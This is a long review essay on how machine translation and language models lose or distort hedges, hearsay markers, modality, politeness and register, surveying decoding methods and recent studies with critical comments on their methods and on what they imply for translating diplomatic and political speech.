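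Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the wording that is most similar, on average, to the model's possible translations. This is the candidate h with the largest sum of p(y|x) × u(y, h) over the possible translations y, where p(y|x) is the probability of y given the source sentence x and the utility function u scores how similar two translations are. Suppose the model gives "We will" a probability of 0.40, "We may have to" 0.22, and other tentative wordings 0.38 in total. Suppose also that u is 1 for identical wordings, 0.7 for two different tentative ones and 0.2 for a tentative and a firm one. "We may have to" then scores 0.22 × 1 + 0.38 × 0.7 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.566, which is higher than the score for "We will", 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.52.

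The result depends on the utility function u. If u scores the similarity between firm and tentative wordings above 0.43 instead of at 0.2, "will" is chosen again. A function that mostly counts shared words could do this, because "We could reconsider our participation" and "We will reconsider our participation" differ in a single word. The method can also produce an awkward compromise. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give the example of a customer-service model told to write either repair steps or an email. The standard method picked a reply that mixed the two. They expect less trouble in translation, where the outputs vary less, but a model whose candidate translations are split between "might" and "will" could still produce "may well".

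Real probabilities are usually spread much more thinly than in the table. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence from dedicated translation systems. For news text between English and German, the 1,000 translations covered less than a tenth of the probability on average. For 46.7% of the English sentences, no two of the German translations were identical. The most likely translation may therefore be only slightly more probable than the next, and Eikema and Aziz call it "essentially arbitrary". The random translations also matched human ones in length and vocabulary better than the output of beam search did. Eikema and Aziz did not count hedges, but their results suggest that a model can learn roughly how often translators hedge and still lose the hedges when the program picks an output.

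These were small systems by today's standards, and developers have since moved towards choosing from large pools of candidates. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, generated 1,024 translations per sentence. With one translation model, about 60% of sentences had achieved nearly all of their possible improvement by 128 candidates, while the others kept improving. Improvement here means a higher score from COMET, an automatic quality metric. In the minimum Bayes risk tests, COMET also guided the selection, so if it overlooked a lost "may", it would do so both when choosing the translation and when scoring it. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's entry in this year's main translation competition. A language model writes and refines several candidates,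 then language models compare them in pairs and vote. Such a panel might choose the tentative reading, or it might score hedges lower, as the reward models do.

### Grammar without a counterpart

The French conditional of hearsay, as in "Le ministre aurait démissionné" ("The minister has reportedly resigned"), is easy to misread because the same verb form has other uses. *Frequency differences in reportative exceptionality and how to account for them* (Mortelmans, 2024) lists hypothetical events, polite softening and the future as seen from the past ("he said he would come"). A model that mistakes hearsay for a hypothetical writes "The minister would have resigned", which implies to English readers that the minister is still in office.

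A model can also drop the marker and write "The minister has resigned". In a study cited by Mortelmans, the linguist Celle found that English writers also tend to render the French hearsay conditional as a plain statement. If the training pairs contain many such sentences, the training objective rewards the model for stating rumours as facts.

Even "reportedly" may not be an exact match. Celle argues that the French conditional casts doubt on the source, whereas "reportedly" only points to one. Mortelmans thinks this goes too far as a general rule, but found in a comparison of newspapers that French writers often use the conditional for claims they reject. German writers hardly ever use the hearsay verb "sollen" this way. A French journalist's sceptical "aurait" can therefore become a neutral rumour in German.

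"Sollen" can mark a claim as hearsay, but it more often expresses an obligation or somebody's plan. "Der Minister soll am Montag zurücktreten" could mean that the minister is due to resign, ought to resign or will reportedly resign on Monday. German also has a special verb form for reported speech. In "Der Minister sagte, die Lage sei stabil. Die Armee habe die Stadt unter Kontrolle", the form "habe" (instead of "hat") shows that the second sentence is still the minister's claim. An English translation needs another "he said" to show this.

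Turkish verb endings can show how a speaker knows about a past event. "Bakan istifa etti" means "The minister resigned", and traditionally implies direct knowledge or firm commitment. "Bakan istifa etmiş" means the speaker heard or inferred that the minister resigned. The English word "resigned" alone does not show which ending a translator into Turkish should use.

Trust in the source also affects which ending Turkish speakers choose. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". The information was second-hand in both cases. Among answers that used either of the two endings, 67.7% had the firm one after trusted sources and 51.8% after doubtful ones. The ten language models they tested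 did not consistently follow this pattern. In the first test, Google's Gemma 3 also used the firm ending more after trusted sources, but it used that ending far more often than the humans did, in 98.5% of cases after trusted sources and 88.9% after doubtful ones. Another model used the firm ending more after doubtful sources. The models were small or fairly old and were filling in blanks rather than translating, so the results are only weak evidence that translation into Turkish could make sentences sound more certain.

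Forms of address are a more familiar mismatch. French speakers choose between "tu" for friends and "vous" for strangers and superiors, while English has only "you". *MASSIVE* (2022), a collection of requests to voice assistants in 51 languages, counts 21 languages with a two-way distinction like this and eight with more levels. The distinction is lost in English, so a president who pointedly calls a rival "tu" just says "you". Language models translating from English have to choose a form, and they seem to guess from the type of text. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), their German was formal in 78.0% of call-centre conversations and 10.6% of casual chats. A transcript of two heads of government joking on the phone could come out formal or informal.

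### English in the middle and sentences in isolation

Some software translates between two other languages through English, usually because there are too few paired texts for direct translation. The Turkish "istifa etmiş", which can mean "reportedly resigned", can then become "resigned" in English and "a démissionné" in French. French could have kept the hearsay with "aurait démissionné", but the English had already lost it. The politeness of "vous" can be lost the same way when French is translated into German, because English "you" is both formal and informal.

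*Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023) describes how translating from Czech to Polish through English can lose the speaker's gender, which past-tense verbs show in Czech and Polish but not in English. In the paper's example, the model was given both the Czech original and the English version, and it got the Polish verbs right. So translating through English is mainly a problem when the software discards the original. The extra step also brought no clear benefit, and the researchers went back to translating directly.

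Software that translates each sentence separately also loses information. When the German "habe" marks reported speech, English needs a phrase like "he said", but the speaker may be named two sentences earlier. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) and *You Are What You Train* (2025) both include polite forms among the choices that can depend on earlier text.

A model given the earlier text may not use it. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* tested translations from English in which only the previous sentence revealed a person's gender. Accuracy averaged 47.0% for the sentence alone, 67.5% with the paragraph and 72.9% with explicit instructions. Gender is easier to score than a speaker's commitment, which may also be harder to state in an instruction. Still, an official who knows that a clause is only a rumour would do well to say so in the prompt rather than rely on the model to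 infer it.

### From "several times" to "more and more"

Context can also push a translation away from the source. Leventhal gives this explanation for ChatGPT's translation of an article in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* about a literacy project run by his laboratory in Mali. The article mentioned that, since the military junta came to power, "meermaals zijn Fransen opgepakt op verdenking van spionage" ("French people have been arrested several times on suspicion of spying"). Leventhal gave ChatGPT a PDF of the scanned article and asked for a French translation. ChatGPT wrote "de plus en plus de Français sont arrêtés" ("more and more French people are being arrested").

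The Dutch describes repeated events, while the French describes a rising trend. Google Translate, which Leventhal treats as the dedicated system in this comparison, correctly wrote "à plusieurs reprises" ("several times"). But in the previous sentence it translated "plotsklaps" ("suddenly") as "brutalement", which also made the passage darker. Leventhal could find only one such arrest in 2025, so even "several times" is questionable.

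Leventhal gives several reasons why the LLM used "de plus en plus" in its French translation. The phrase is very common in French reporting on politics and security, and nearby words like "junta" and "espionage" may make it even more likely. Preference training rewards text that reads naturally. Once the model has written "de", the rest of the stock phrase is very likely to follow. He suggests that English has fewer such phrases, which might explain why the LLM stayed closer to the Dutch when it translated into English.

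This explanation fits how the models work, but it is a hypothesis drawn from one example in a translation company's magazine. Leventhal inferred the probabilities from how common the phrase is and did not measure them. The point about "de" explains how the phrase continued but not why it began. The scan is another possible cause, since the model had to read the words off the page before translating them. A fair test would run the sentence many times, with and without the article around it, and replace Mali and the junta with something harmless. If "more and more" then disappeared, the explanation would be much more plausible.

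### Too literal and still wrong

Leventhal's case suggests that LLMs translate too freely, but a much larger study suggests the opposite. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, May 2026) tests an old idea in translation studies, that translations become less literal as people draft and revise them. The study used 960 English passages from news, fiction, social media and audio transcripts. It compared professional translations of these passages into 54 languages and regional varieties with the output of six LLMs and two dedicated translation systems.

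The literalness index combines six automatic measures and runs from 0 (freest) to 1 (most literal). Some measures compare the order of word classes and the grammatical structure of the source and the translation, and others check how many words have a counterpart and how close the meanings are. In a test on idioms, the best measures nearly always scored literal translations higher than free ones. For example, a French translation of "I have other fish to fry" should score higher if it mentions fish. Human annotators broadly confirmed the results on a sample of the real data.

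The human translations averaged 0.582 for literalness. The dedicated systems, using beam search, scored between 0.61 and 0.62, and so did the Qwen 3 language models. The larger Gemma 4 model was closer to the humans, at 0.594. When the dedicated systems drew words at random instead, they came closer still, at 0.590 and 0.583, but their error scores nearly doubled. So the way a program picks words can make a translation more literal, independently of what the model has learned.

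"Too literal" here means more literal than professional translators, and the differences are fairly small. All the source texts were English, none of the models is among today's strongest, and the study excluded translations with high error scores from the literalness comparison. Its results contradict the simple claim that LLMs embellish while dedicated systems copy, but they don't rule out that ChatGPT embellished a particular Dutch sentence.

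More importantly, the index measures how closely a translation follows the source's phrasing, and a close translation can still get the strength wrong. A diplomat who says "I'm afraid we cannot sign" is refusing politely. The literal French "J'ai peur que nous ne puissions pas signer" sounds like a real worry that signing might be impossible, which turns the refusal into a doubt. The freer "Malheureusement, nous ne pouvons pas signer" ("Unfortunately, we cannot sign") keeps the refusal firm.

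A translation can also change the strength of a sentence while barely changing its phrasing. If "We could reconsider our participation" becomes the French for "We will reconsider our participation", the structure stays the same and nearly every word still has a counterpart, so the index would hardly move. It would probably move more if a careful translator restructured the sentence to keep the hint.

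Asking an LLM to improve its translation doesn't reliably help. When Marmonier and colleagues told LLMs to keep improving their own translations, the wording became freer, and the Gemma 4 models' versions ended up much less literal than human translations. Freer wording can fix the translation of the diplomat's refusal, but it also gives the model more chances to replace a hedge. When the LLMs edited human translations, they rewrote between 87% and 99% of the passages. A press office that asks one of these models to polish a finished translation should expect changes almost everywhere, including in sentences where a translator chose "may" deliberately.

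## Evidence on hedges and certainty

Human translators also add, change and drop hedges, so knowing how often professionals omit a word like "perhaps" helps in judging a machine translation that leaves it out.

### How people translate hedges

Fu and Wang (2021), in *Hedging in interpreted and spontaneous speeches*, compared interpreters' English at Chinese political press briefings with speakers' spontaneous English at American ones. The interpreted speech contained significantly fewer hedges and a narrower range of them. The interpreters may have dropped hedges while trying to keep up, or the Chinese spokespeople may have hedged less in the first place, for example because they were reading out agreed lines. Separating the two explanations would require the Chinese originals. Li (2018), in *Mediation through modality shifts in Chinese-English government press conference interpreting*, compares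 originals with interpretations and treats the changes in modality as mediation by the interpreter.

Jiang and Zhang (2023), in *Hedges in Bidirectional Translations of Publicity-Oriented Documents*, also compared source texts with their translations. For Chinese to English, they used the Chinese premier's annual reports on the work of the government from 2000 to 2004 and from 2018 to 2022, with the official English versions. For English to Chinese, they used United Nations annual reports from 2018 to 2022 and their Chinese versions. They searched all the texts for a fixed list of hedges and matched each hedge to its counterpart in the other language.

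| Texts | Kept | Added | Changed | Dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese government reports, 2000–2004, into English | 215 | 18 | 19 | 3 |
| Chinese government reports, 2018–2022, into English | 368 | 42 | 32 | 5 |
| UN annual reports, 2018–2022, into Chinese | 324 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

These translators dropped only one or two hedges in a hundred, and when they translated into English they added far more than they dropped. Some additions were politically convenient. The 2003 report described the government's efforts to correct unhealthy tendencies in "the departments and trades", but the English version has "some departments and trades", which makes corruption sound less widespread. In 2018 the government promised "more than 30 billion yuan" for rural development, which became a weaker promise of "around 30 billion yuan" in English. Jiang and Zhang suggest that the translator was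 being careful because the money was only budgeted.

One of the dropped hedges is the "can" in a UN report's warning that organised crime linked to arms trafficking "can derail efforts towards peace". The Chinese version uses "huì", which Jiang and Zhang translate back as "will". They think the translator wanted to show that the Chinese government shared the UN's concern. That is hard to believe, because the UN issued the report and presumably translated it too. "Huì" can also mean that something tends to happen, so the Chinese may be closer to "can" than their back-translation suggests.

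The number of hedges in the English reports is mostly explained by the Chinese source texts rather than by the translators. The English reports contained 249 hedges in the earlier period and 437 in the later one, while the number in the Chinese originals rose from 217 to 373. Jiang and Zhang attribute part of the remaining increase to a policy of making translations more appealing to foreign readers.

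Much of that increase may be unrelated to hedging. The list includes "based on", "-based" and "in accordance with", on the theory that such phrases attribute a claim to a source. This category accounts for 285 of the 437 hedges in the later translations, and it includes "law-based governance" and "market-based exchange rate mechanism", which don't make anything less certain. Without the category, the count rises from 144 to 152 while the texts grow by a third, so the other hedges became rarer per word. The matched pairs in the table also include these phrases, and a translator has little reason to drop the "based" from "market-based".

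The later English reports have more hedges than the Chinese originals in total but fewer per thousand words (4.58 against 6.86), because the English versions are much longer. The matched pairs are better evidence than either count of whether the translation kept the premier's "some". They also show human translation under good conditions, since several government departments work together on the English report. A simultaneous interpreter probably loses more hedges.

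### Modal verbs in speeches and judgments

Few studies directly test how language models translate modal verbs in diplomatic, legal or parliamentary text. The closest is *A tale of two 'contexts'* (Gao and Wang, 2026), which compared ChatGPT-4o's English translations of 16 Chinese speeches, given at the UN General Assembly between 2008 and 2023, with those of the UN's interpreters. The prompts included the speaker's position, the year, the audience and the political background. ChatGPT still used "must" and passive constructions more than the interpreters, who more often chose "should" or "need to".

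*Lingnan University study*, a press summary from Asia Research News, quotes two translations from a speech about the pandemic. The interpreter said, "We need to enhance coordinated global COVID-19 response". ChatGPT wrote, "International joint prevention and control must be strengthened". ChatGPT's "must" is firmer than the interpreter's "need to", but without "we", its version doesn't say who must act.

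The summary treats this as a weakness of the AI, but it doesn't quote the Chinese, and the interpreters may be the ones who changed the strength of the obligation. Chinese speeches often make such appeals with "yào", which can mean "must", "need to" or "should", and often leave out the subject, so a translator into English has to decide how strong the obligation is and who bears it. Gao and Wang describe the interpreters as actively adjusting the speeches to fit the speakers' ideological position, and ChatGPT as tending to translate literally. If the Chinese said "must", the interpreters would have to justify their softer wording under AUSIT's rule against softening. However, a delegation can also give interpreters an English text in advance, in which case a "should" might be the Chinese government's own choice.

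ChatGPT's preference for "must" is unlikely to be a general habit of language models. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) counted words like "must", "should" and "have to" in original text by models and people, and the models used them less than people did in all four collections. In student essays, the rates were 25.3 per 10,000 words for the model and 52.9 for the students. So the "must" in the UN speeches more likely came from the Chinese wording, or from official translations that the model saw in training.

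*Evaluating the translation of deontic and epistemic modal expressions in legal texts* (Su, Kwok and Liu, 2026) compared human and GPT-4 translations of 50 Hong Kong court judgments, tracking three kinds of change in modal expressions. An expression can change category, as when "may" shifts from permission to possibility. It can change value, as from "may" to "must". It can also change orientation, which is roughly whether the writer presents a judgment as personal ("I think") or as a fact about the world ("it is likely"). GPT-4 kept the basic patterns and generally followed the norms of legal translation, but it made more of these changes than the human translators did and used less varied wording. This is stronger evidence against machine translation than the UN comparison, because the study counted changes from the source text, not just differences from a human translation.

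Google Translate, a dedicated translation system, also reduced word variety in a small test on political speech. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (Comstock, Sharma and Belov, 2025) compared its English translations of the Russian president's press conferences at G8 and G20 summits from 2000 to 2015 with the Kremlin's. The comparison used word lists that included epistemic words, which express degrees of belief or certainty. The human translators used a slightly wider range of words than the Russian originals, while Google Translate used a narrower range and repeated words more often.

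Using fewer synonyms can erase distinctions, though it does not necessarily make a text firmer. If a system wrote "probably" for both the Russian "veroyatno" ("probably") and "vidimo" ("apparently"), the reader would no longer know whether the speaker was estimating or inferring from something seen. The Russian transcripts had only 12,338 words, so Comstock and colleagues also looked at three Russian novels. They found a similar pattern there, and the difference between human and machine translations was statistically significant for epistemic words.

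### Round trips through another language

Larger experiments on certainty use other kinds of text. Two of them use round-trip translation, in which software translates an English text into another language and back. Researchers then compare the two English versions, so they don't need judges who read both languages.

*The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* (2026) put 600 BBC News articles through 12 rounds of translation. Its 17 configurations varied the intermediate language, the translation model and the arrangement of the chain. Hedges became rarer, while evidential markers and factive markers became more common. A factive marker, such as "reveal" or "know", presents what follows as true. In an invented example, "The minister suggested that the talks might fail" could gradually become "The minister revealed that the talks would fail". The increase in evidential markers doesn't necessarily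 make the text more cautious, because some, such as "reportedly", distance the writer from a claim, while others, such as "as the figures show", support it.

Twelve rounds amount to 24 translations, but someone reading a foreign speech normally reads text that has been translated once. The study's abstract reports the trend over the whole chain without a figure for the first round, so it doesn't show how many hedges one round trip removes, let alone one translation. Dividing the total effect by twelve wouldn't give a safe estimate, because in experiments on repeated rewriting in English, nearly all of the change came at the first step for one kind of text and built up gradually for another.

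In *CONFI-Lingual*, Chechelnitsky, Lakshmy and colleagues had GPT-4o translate English sentences with expressions like "I'm pretty certain it's" into another language and back once. They did this for 17 languages, with 210 round trips per language and 3,570 overall. A scoring program then rated each sentence by how many people would be willing to rely on an AI's answer phrased that way. The score stayed about the same in 74.6% of cases, rose in 15.2% and fell in 10.2%.

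The tilt towards more confidence is statistically significant, but the other numbers are less informative than they look. The researchers counted a shift when it exceeded one standard deviation of all the shifts. Some sentences will nearly always exceed such a threshold, even if every change is tiny, so "a quarter of expressions changed" would be misleading. The threshold was 0.0321, while the scoring program's average error on test phrases was 0.314. If both numbers are on the same scale, the error is about ten times the threshold, although errors that affect both versions of a sentence in the same way would cancel out. The paper's formula subtracts the final score from the original, so a positive result would mean a loss of confidence. The text consistently treats positive results as gains, so the formula is probably a mistake.

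The direction of change also varied by language. In seven of the 17 languages, including Mandarin and Japanese, increases were not significantly more likely than decreases. Some individual changes were odd. After translation into Kannada, a language of southern India, and back, "I'm pretty certain it's" became "it may be surprising that".

In *CONFI-Lingual*, Chechelnitsky and colleagues compared the confidence shifts in six languages with ratings from CometKiwi, a program that scores a translation without a human translation to compare it with. They found no significant relationship. An office that checks its machine translations with such a program shouldn't assume that a high score means the hedges are intact.

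Round trips are also limited for diplomatic text because each translation forces a choice between the readings of an ambiguous sentence. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that uses round trips, leaves out intentionally ambiguous sentences for this reason. So neither of these experiments can provide much evidence about clauses that negotiators left ambiguous on purpose.

### Rewriting in English

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures on certainty, but it studies rewriting within English rather than translation. Five models rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. In one case, a report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

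GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain, with neither version labeled as the original. The table shows the lowest and highest shares of rewrites that changed the certainty in either direction.

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 64.0% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Rewrite a scientific finding as newspaper text | 44.3% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 75.3% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |
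| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 38.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 12.5% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |

These rates include slight changes as well as clear ones, and people often disagree about whether one sentence sounds surer than another, so the direction of the changes is more informative. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were the exceptions. On the scientific texts, both raised and lowered certainty about equally often. On the radiology texts, Llama lowered it more often than it raised it, while GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it.

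Tentative sentences have more room to become firmer, but this does not fully explain the imbalance. On the scientific texts, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences firmer but weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

Human journalists alter certainty as well. When Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to news texts that people had written about the scientific findings, it detected a change in 23.9%, roughly half the best model's rate on the newspaper task. The comparison isn't controlled, since the journalists had more context and different aims, but it suggests that the models weren't merely imitating an average science reporter.

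Belem and colleagues used the scientific claims to test whether models strengthen claims they agree with and weaken the rest, which would be alarming in politics. They found no meaningful relationship between a model's own opinion of a claim and how it changed the certainty. This may not hold for contested political claims.

Larger models did better only on some tasks. On the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences, compared with 74.8% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4, at 46.1%, was no better than its smallest version. On radiology paraphrases, Opus and Haiku had similar rates of 27.4% and 29.1%. These results give no strong reason to expect greater capability alone to solve the problem, though developers have since released stronger models.

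Distortion also depended on how the program picked words. Most of the tests drew words partly at random, as chatbots commonly do. When the researchers switched to greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest next word, distortion rose by 9% to 20% depending on the model, and most of the additional changes were towards more certainty. This fits the earlier point that decoding favours common wordings, if the common wording is the firm one. Belem and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies, including *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which examined factual drift in chains of translations. In those studies, less random word choice reduced the distortion of information, so a setting that makes a model more faithful in one respect can make it less faithful in another.

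When sentences were paraphrased repeatedly, most of the change in the scientific sentences came with the first paraphrase, and four more added little. In the radiology sentences, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share it had made less certain hardly changed. This may be because the radiology sentences contained about three times as many words that express doubt, which left more to lose at each step, but the experiment does not establish this. If so, a heavily hedged diplomatic statement would behave more like a radiology report, and it might lose a little doubt at each step as it passes through a machine translation, an AI summary and a chatbot's answer.

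Belem and colleagues found that it helped only partly to tell the models to keep the meaning, invent nothing and leave the certainty unchanged. Together, these three instructions cut the average rate of change from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for newspaper text. The instruction about certainty also removed most of the bias, so that the models weakened sentences about as often as they strengthened them. That may be enough for an analyst tracking the average tone of a thousand speeches, but an embassy that has to answer one statement could still be misled about how certain it was.

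It is uncertain how much of this applies to translation. Translation could be safer than paraphrasing in English, because a paraphrase is supposed to use different words, whereas a translator can often find a close counterpart for "may". It could also be riskier, because a translator may have to handle forms that English lacks, such as a French conditional or a Turkish verb ending. Longer texts may also be safer. When the models worked on whole abstracts and whole radiology reports, the rates dropped to 15.0–24.8% for the abstracts and 2.0–5.0% for the reports, though increases in certainty still outnumbered decreases in nearly every case. Belem and colleagues haven't yet checked their method for whole documents against human judgments.

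### The same hedge for different readers

A translation that keeps every hedge can still change how sure the speaker sounds, because readers of different languages don't give hedges the same weight. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, with 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, all with advanced English. Participants saw difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, along with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language.

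Participants relied on hedged answers about as much in French and German as in English, but more in Japanese. They also relied more on confident phrasings in Japanese, 78.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for English across all the groups. Rathi and colleagues favour the explanation that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers learn to discount them. When the researchers had GPT-4o answer questions in Japanese, 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak ones like "I think".

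The researchers chose the test's hedges separately in each language from what models had written, and matched them by how strong native speakers had judged them, so the hedges were not exact translations of each other. The result therefore concerns hedges of similar rated strength, which is close to what a good translator would aim for.

Suppose a Japanese minister says, "Gōi wa kanō da to omoimasu", literally "I think that an agreement is possible". Japanese speakers add "to omoimasu" ("I think") to many sentences out of habit or modesty, so the English "I think", though correct, may make the minister sound less sure to English readers than to Japanese ones. "An agreement is possible" might be closer in strength, but it removes any doubt the minister did have, and a translator can't tell from the sentence alone whether there was any. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely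 on plain statements even more than on ones with a confident phrase such as "I'm certain", so "An agreement is possible" may well sound firmer than the translator intended.

In their study of seven languages, Terranova and colleagues asked readers how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was correct, whereas Rathi and colleagues asked whether people would act on the answer. Terranova's Japanese readers gave confident phrasings lower probabilities than other readers did, while the Japanese speakers in the bilingual test relied on such phrasings more. Both results can hold, because a reader can hear some doubt in an answer and still decide that it is good enough. Foreign ministries have to make both judgments, so neither study supports a simple rule such as "make Japanese hedges slightly firmer in English".

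Terranova and colleagues also found that languages differ most at the extremes. Ten of the 21 language pairs differed significantly on the least confident phrases, but only two did on moderately confident ones. A translator may therefore be safer with the equivalent of "probably" than with "I have only the faintest idea" or "I am almost certain". At most ten people per language rated the phrases, so the study could have missed smaller differences. Both studies used an AI's answers to factual questions, and readers may be much more suspicious of a politician's "I think" than of a chatbot's.

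Round-trip tests can miss this kind of change. If "I think" is translated as "to omoimasu" and then back into "I think", the two English sentences match, even if a Japanese reader would hear hardly any doubt in "to omoimasu".

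## Evidence on politeness, register and emotional force

Researchers have tested how machine translation handles politeness and anger mostly on Wikipedia arguments, film subtitles and tweets, and hardly at all on politicians' speeches. The tests still cover things politicians do on purpose, such as refusing politely or insulting a rival.

### Drift towards the middle

The most direct test of politeness comes from *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a separate model for each language to score politeness, using discussions between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese that native speakers had rated. Scores run from 0 (rudest) to 1 (most polite). "This has already been debated to death" scores 0.024, while "Oh I believe this was already debated!" scores 0.465. They then had software translate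 the texts and compared each translation's score with the original's. They did the same for formality and intimacy, using other kinds of online posts.

Google Translate did best, with an average correlation of 0.58 between the politeness scores of originals and translations, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an 11-billion-parameter Llama model did about as well, and two smaller models did much worse. All of these systems are now old. Some of the shortfall from 1 is measurement error, since the politeness scorers were typically off by about 0.16 on test texts.

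A correlation misses any change that affects all texts alike. If a translation made every sentence in a debate 0.2 more polite, the correlation would still be 1. The spread of the scores is more revealing. The standard deviation of politeness was lower in translations from English than in texts by native speakers: 0.17 versus 0.23 in Spanish, 0.09 versus 0.20 in Japanese, and 0.13 versus 0.20 in Chinese. Very rude and very polite sentences had almost disappeared. The native and translated texts were different discussions, and the scorers may give middling scores to prose that reads like a translation, but these factors probably don't fully explain a drop of more than half in Japanese.

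Suppose one ambassador calls a proposal "an insult to this assembly" and another thanks "our dearest friends" for it. If translation makes both statements more neutral, the first ambassador might call the proposal "disrespectful" and the second might thank "our partners". Readers would then underestimate how far apart the two governments are.

Much of this loss seems avoidable. When Havaldar and colleagues told the model to preserve the style, the average correlation for politeness rose from 0.53 to 0.60, and the correlation for translation into Japanese rose from 0.39 to 0.55. Adding five sentences by native writers, chosen to match the style of the source, raised the average to 0.70.

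### Honorifics and forms of address

Some languages build respect into their grammar. A Hindi speaker who reports that the president has arrived normally uses a plural verb, "rashtrapati aaye". The singular "aaya" is disrespectful, and English "arrived" doesn't indicate which to use. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) compares honorifics in Wikipedia with those in text written by language models. When GPT-4o translated passages that named the person into Hindi, it used honorifics in 56.1% of cases, compared with 86.6% in Hindi Wikipedia. In Bengali, most models used more honorifics than Wikipedia when they wrote from scratch, so a general instruction to be more respectful would bring Hindi closer to Wikipedia's usage but move Bengali further from it. Wikipedia is only a rough standard, because its articles aren't translations of the same passages.

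According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), systems that translate from English into Japanese are often too casual or prone to misusing honorific speech unless the user can control the formality.

*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) reports the largest recent test that covers honorifics. Ten systems translated lines from film and television subtitles between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, in 5,624 scenarios. For each scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 16 yes-or-no criteria and judged the translations against them. Every system did best on meaning, worse on tone and intention, and worst on honorifics, register and other social expectations.

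In one Indonesian line, a speaker tells someone called Zhiya that nobody can change the past. Google Translate's Korean version has the right meaning but met only 2 of 23 criteria, because the line needed warmth and the translation uses a formal verb ending that suits a news broadcast. That score looks too harsh. When Haznitrama and Oh compared the judge with native speakers, they estimated that its scores were up to 18.8 points too low in three of the four languages. Agreement between the judge and the native speakers was also lowest on honorifics and register, so the size of the decline is uncertain. *Generative AI*, a post by the GDELT Project, which monitors news media worldwide, likewise describes conventional systems as too formal and LLMs as better with colloquial language.

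In Haznitrama and Oh's main test, the LLMs received a description of the scene and the speakers' relationship, while the dedicated translation systems received only the sentence, so the test can't show which type of system translates tone better. But it does show that context helps. On about 1,090 difficult scenarios, seven models met 36.4% of the criteria when told only to translate and 40.3% when given a description of the situation. Structured instructions about the purpose and tone raised this to 49.0%, and notes on the two languages and cultures raised it to 51.3%.

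Ranuntu and Qarimah, in *Can AI Speak Diplomacy?*, compared Google Translate, DeepL and ChatGPT on a very small set of political text. Their printed samples are seven sentences from Donald Trump's 2025 inaugural address and five from a Thai prime minister's speech to the UN, translated into Indonesian. They rank ChatGPT first, with 98 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. But they also label ChatGPT's output the "reference baseline" in their table, so the score is hard to interpret.

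The sample translations into Indonesian differ in how they handle "our", which can be "kita" if the listener is included or "kami" if not. Trump's passage begins "Our sovereignty will be reclaimed. Our safety will be restored." Google Translate and ChatGPT use "kita" both times. DeepL uses "kita" for the sovereignty but "kami" for the safety, which apparently excludes the audience from the second promise. ChatGPT weakens the "weaponization" of the Justice Department to its "use", though it keeps the words for "vicious" and "violent".

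### Cultural knowledge and stronger feelings

*Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that knowing the target culture well can make a model worse at preserving tone. Six systems, including Google Translate, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, translated English tweets into Bengali and Greek. The tweets already had labels for how depressed the writer seemed or what kind of irony the tweet contained. Three language models labelled the translations, and native speakers settled the unclear cases. The researchers counted a change of label as drift.

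With a plain prompt, translation preserved the label "severely depressed" in 78% to 89% of cases, depending on the system and language, but preserved "mildly depressed" in only 47% to 59%. Kabir and colleagues conclude that translation makes milder cases look more severe. Translation preserved the label for situational irony in only a fifth to a third of cases.

Translation may not be the main cause of these changes. Kabir and colleagues don't report running the same three models on the English originals, where the models' labels might also have differed from the original ones. Their test on product reviews makes this likely. After translation, the models' labels matched the originals for about 90% of positive and negative reviews but only 40% to 48% of neutral (three-star) reviews, whichever of the six systems did the translating. Such different systems are unlikely to damage neutral reviews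 to nearly the same extent, so it is more plausible that the labelling models rarely classify three-star reviews as neutral.

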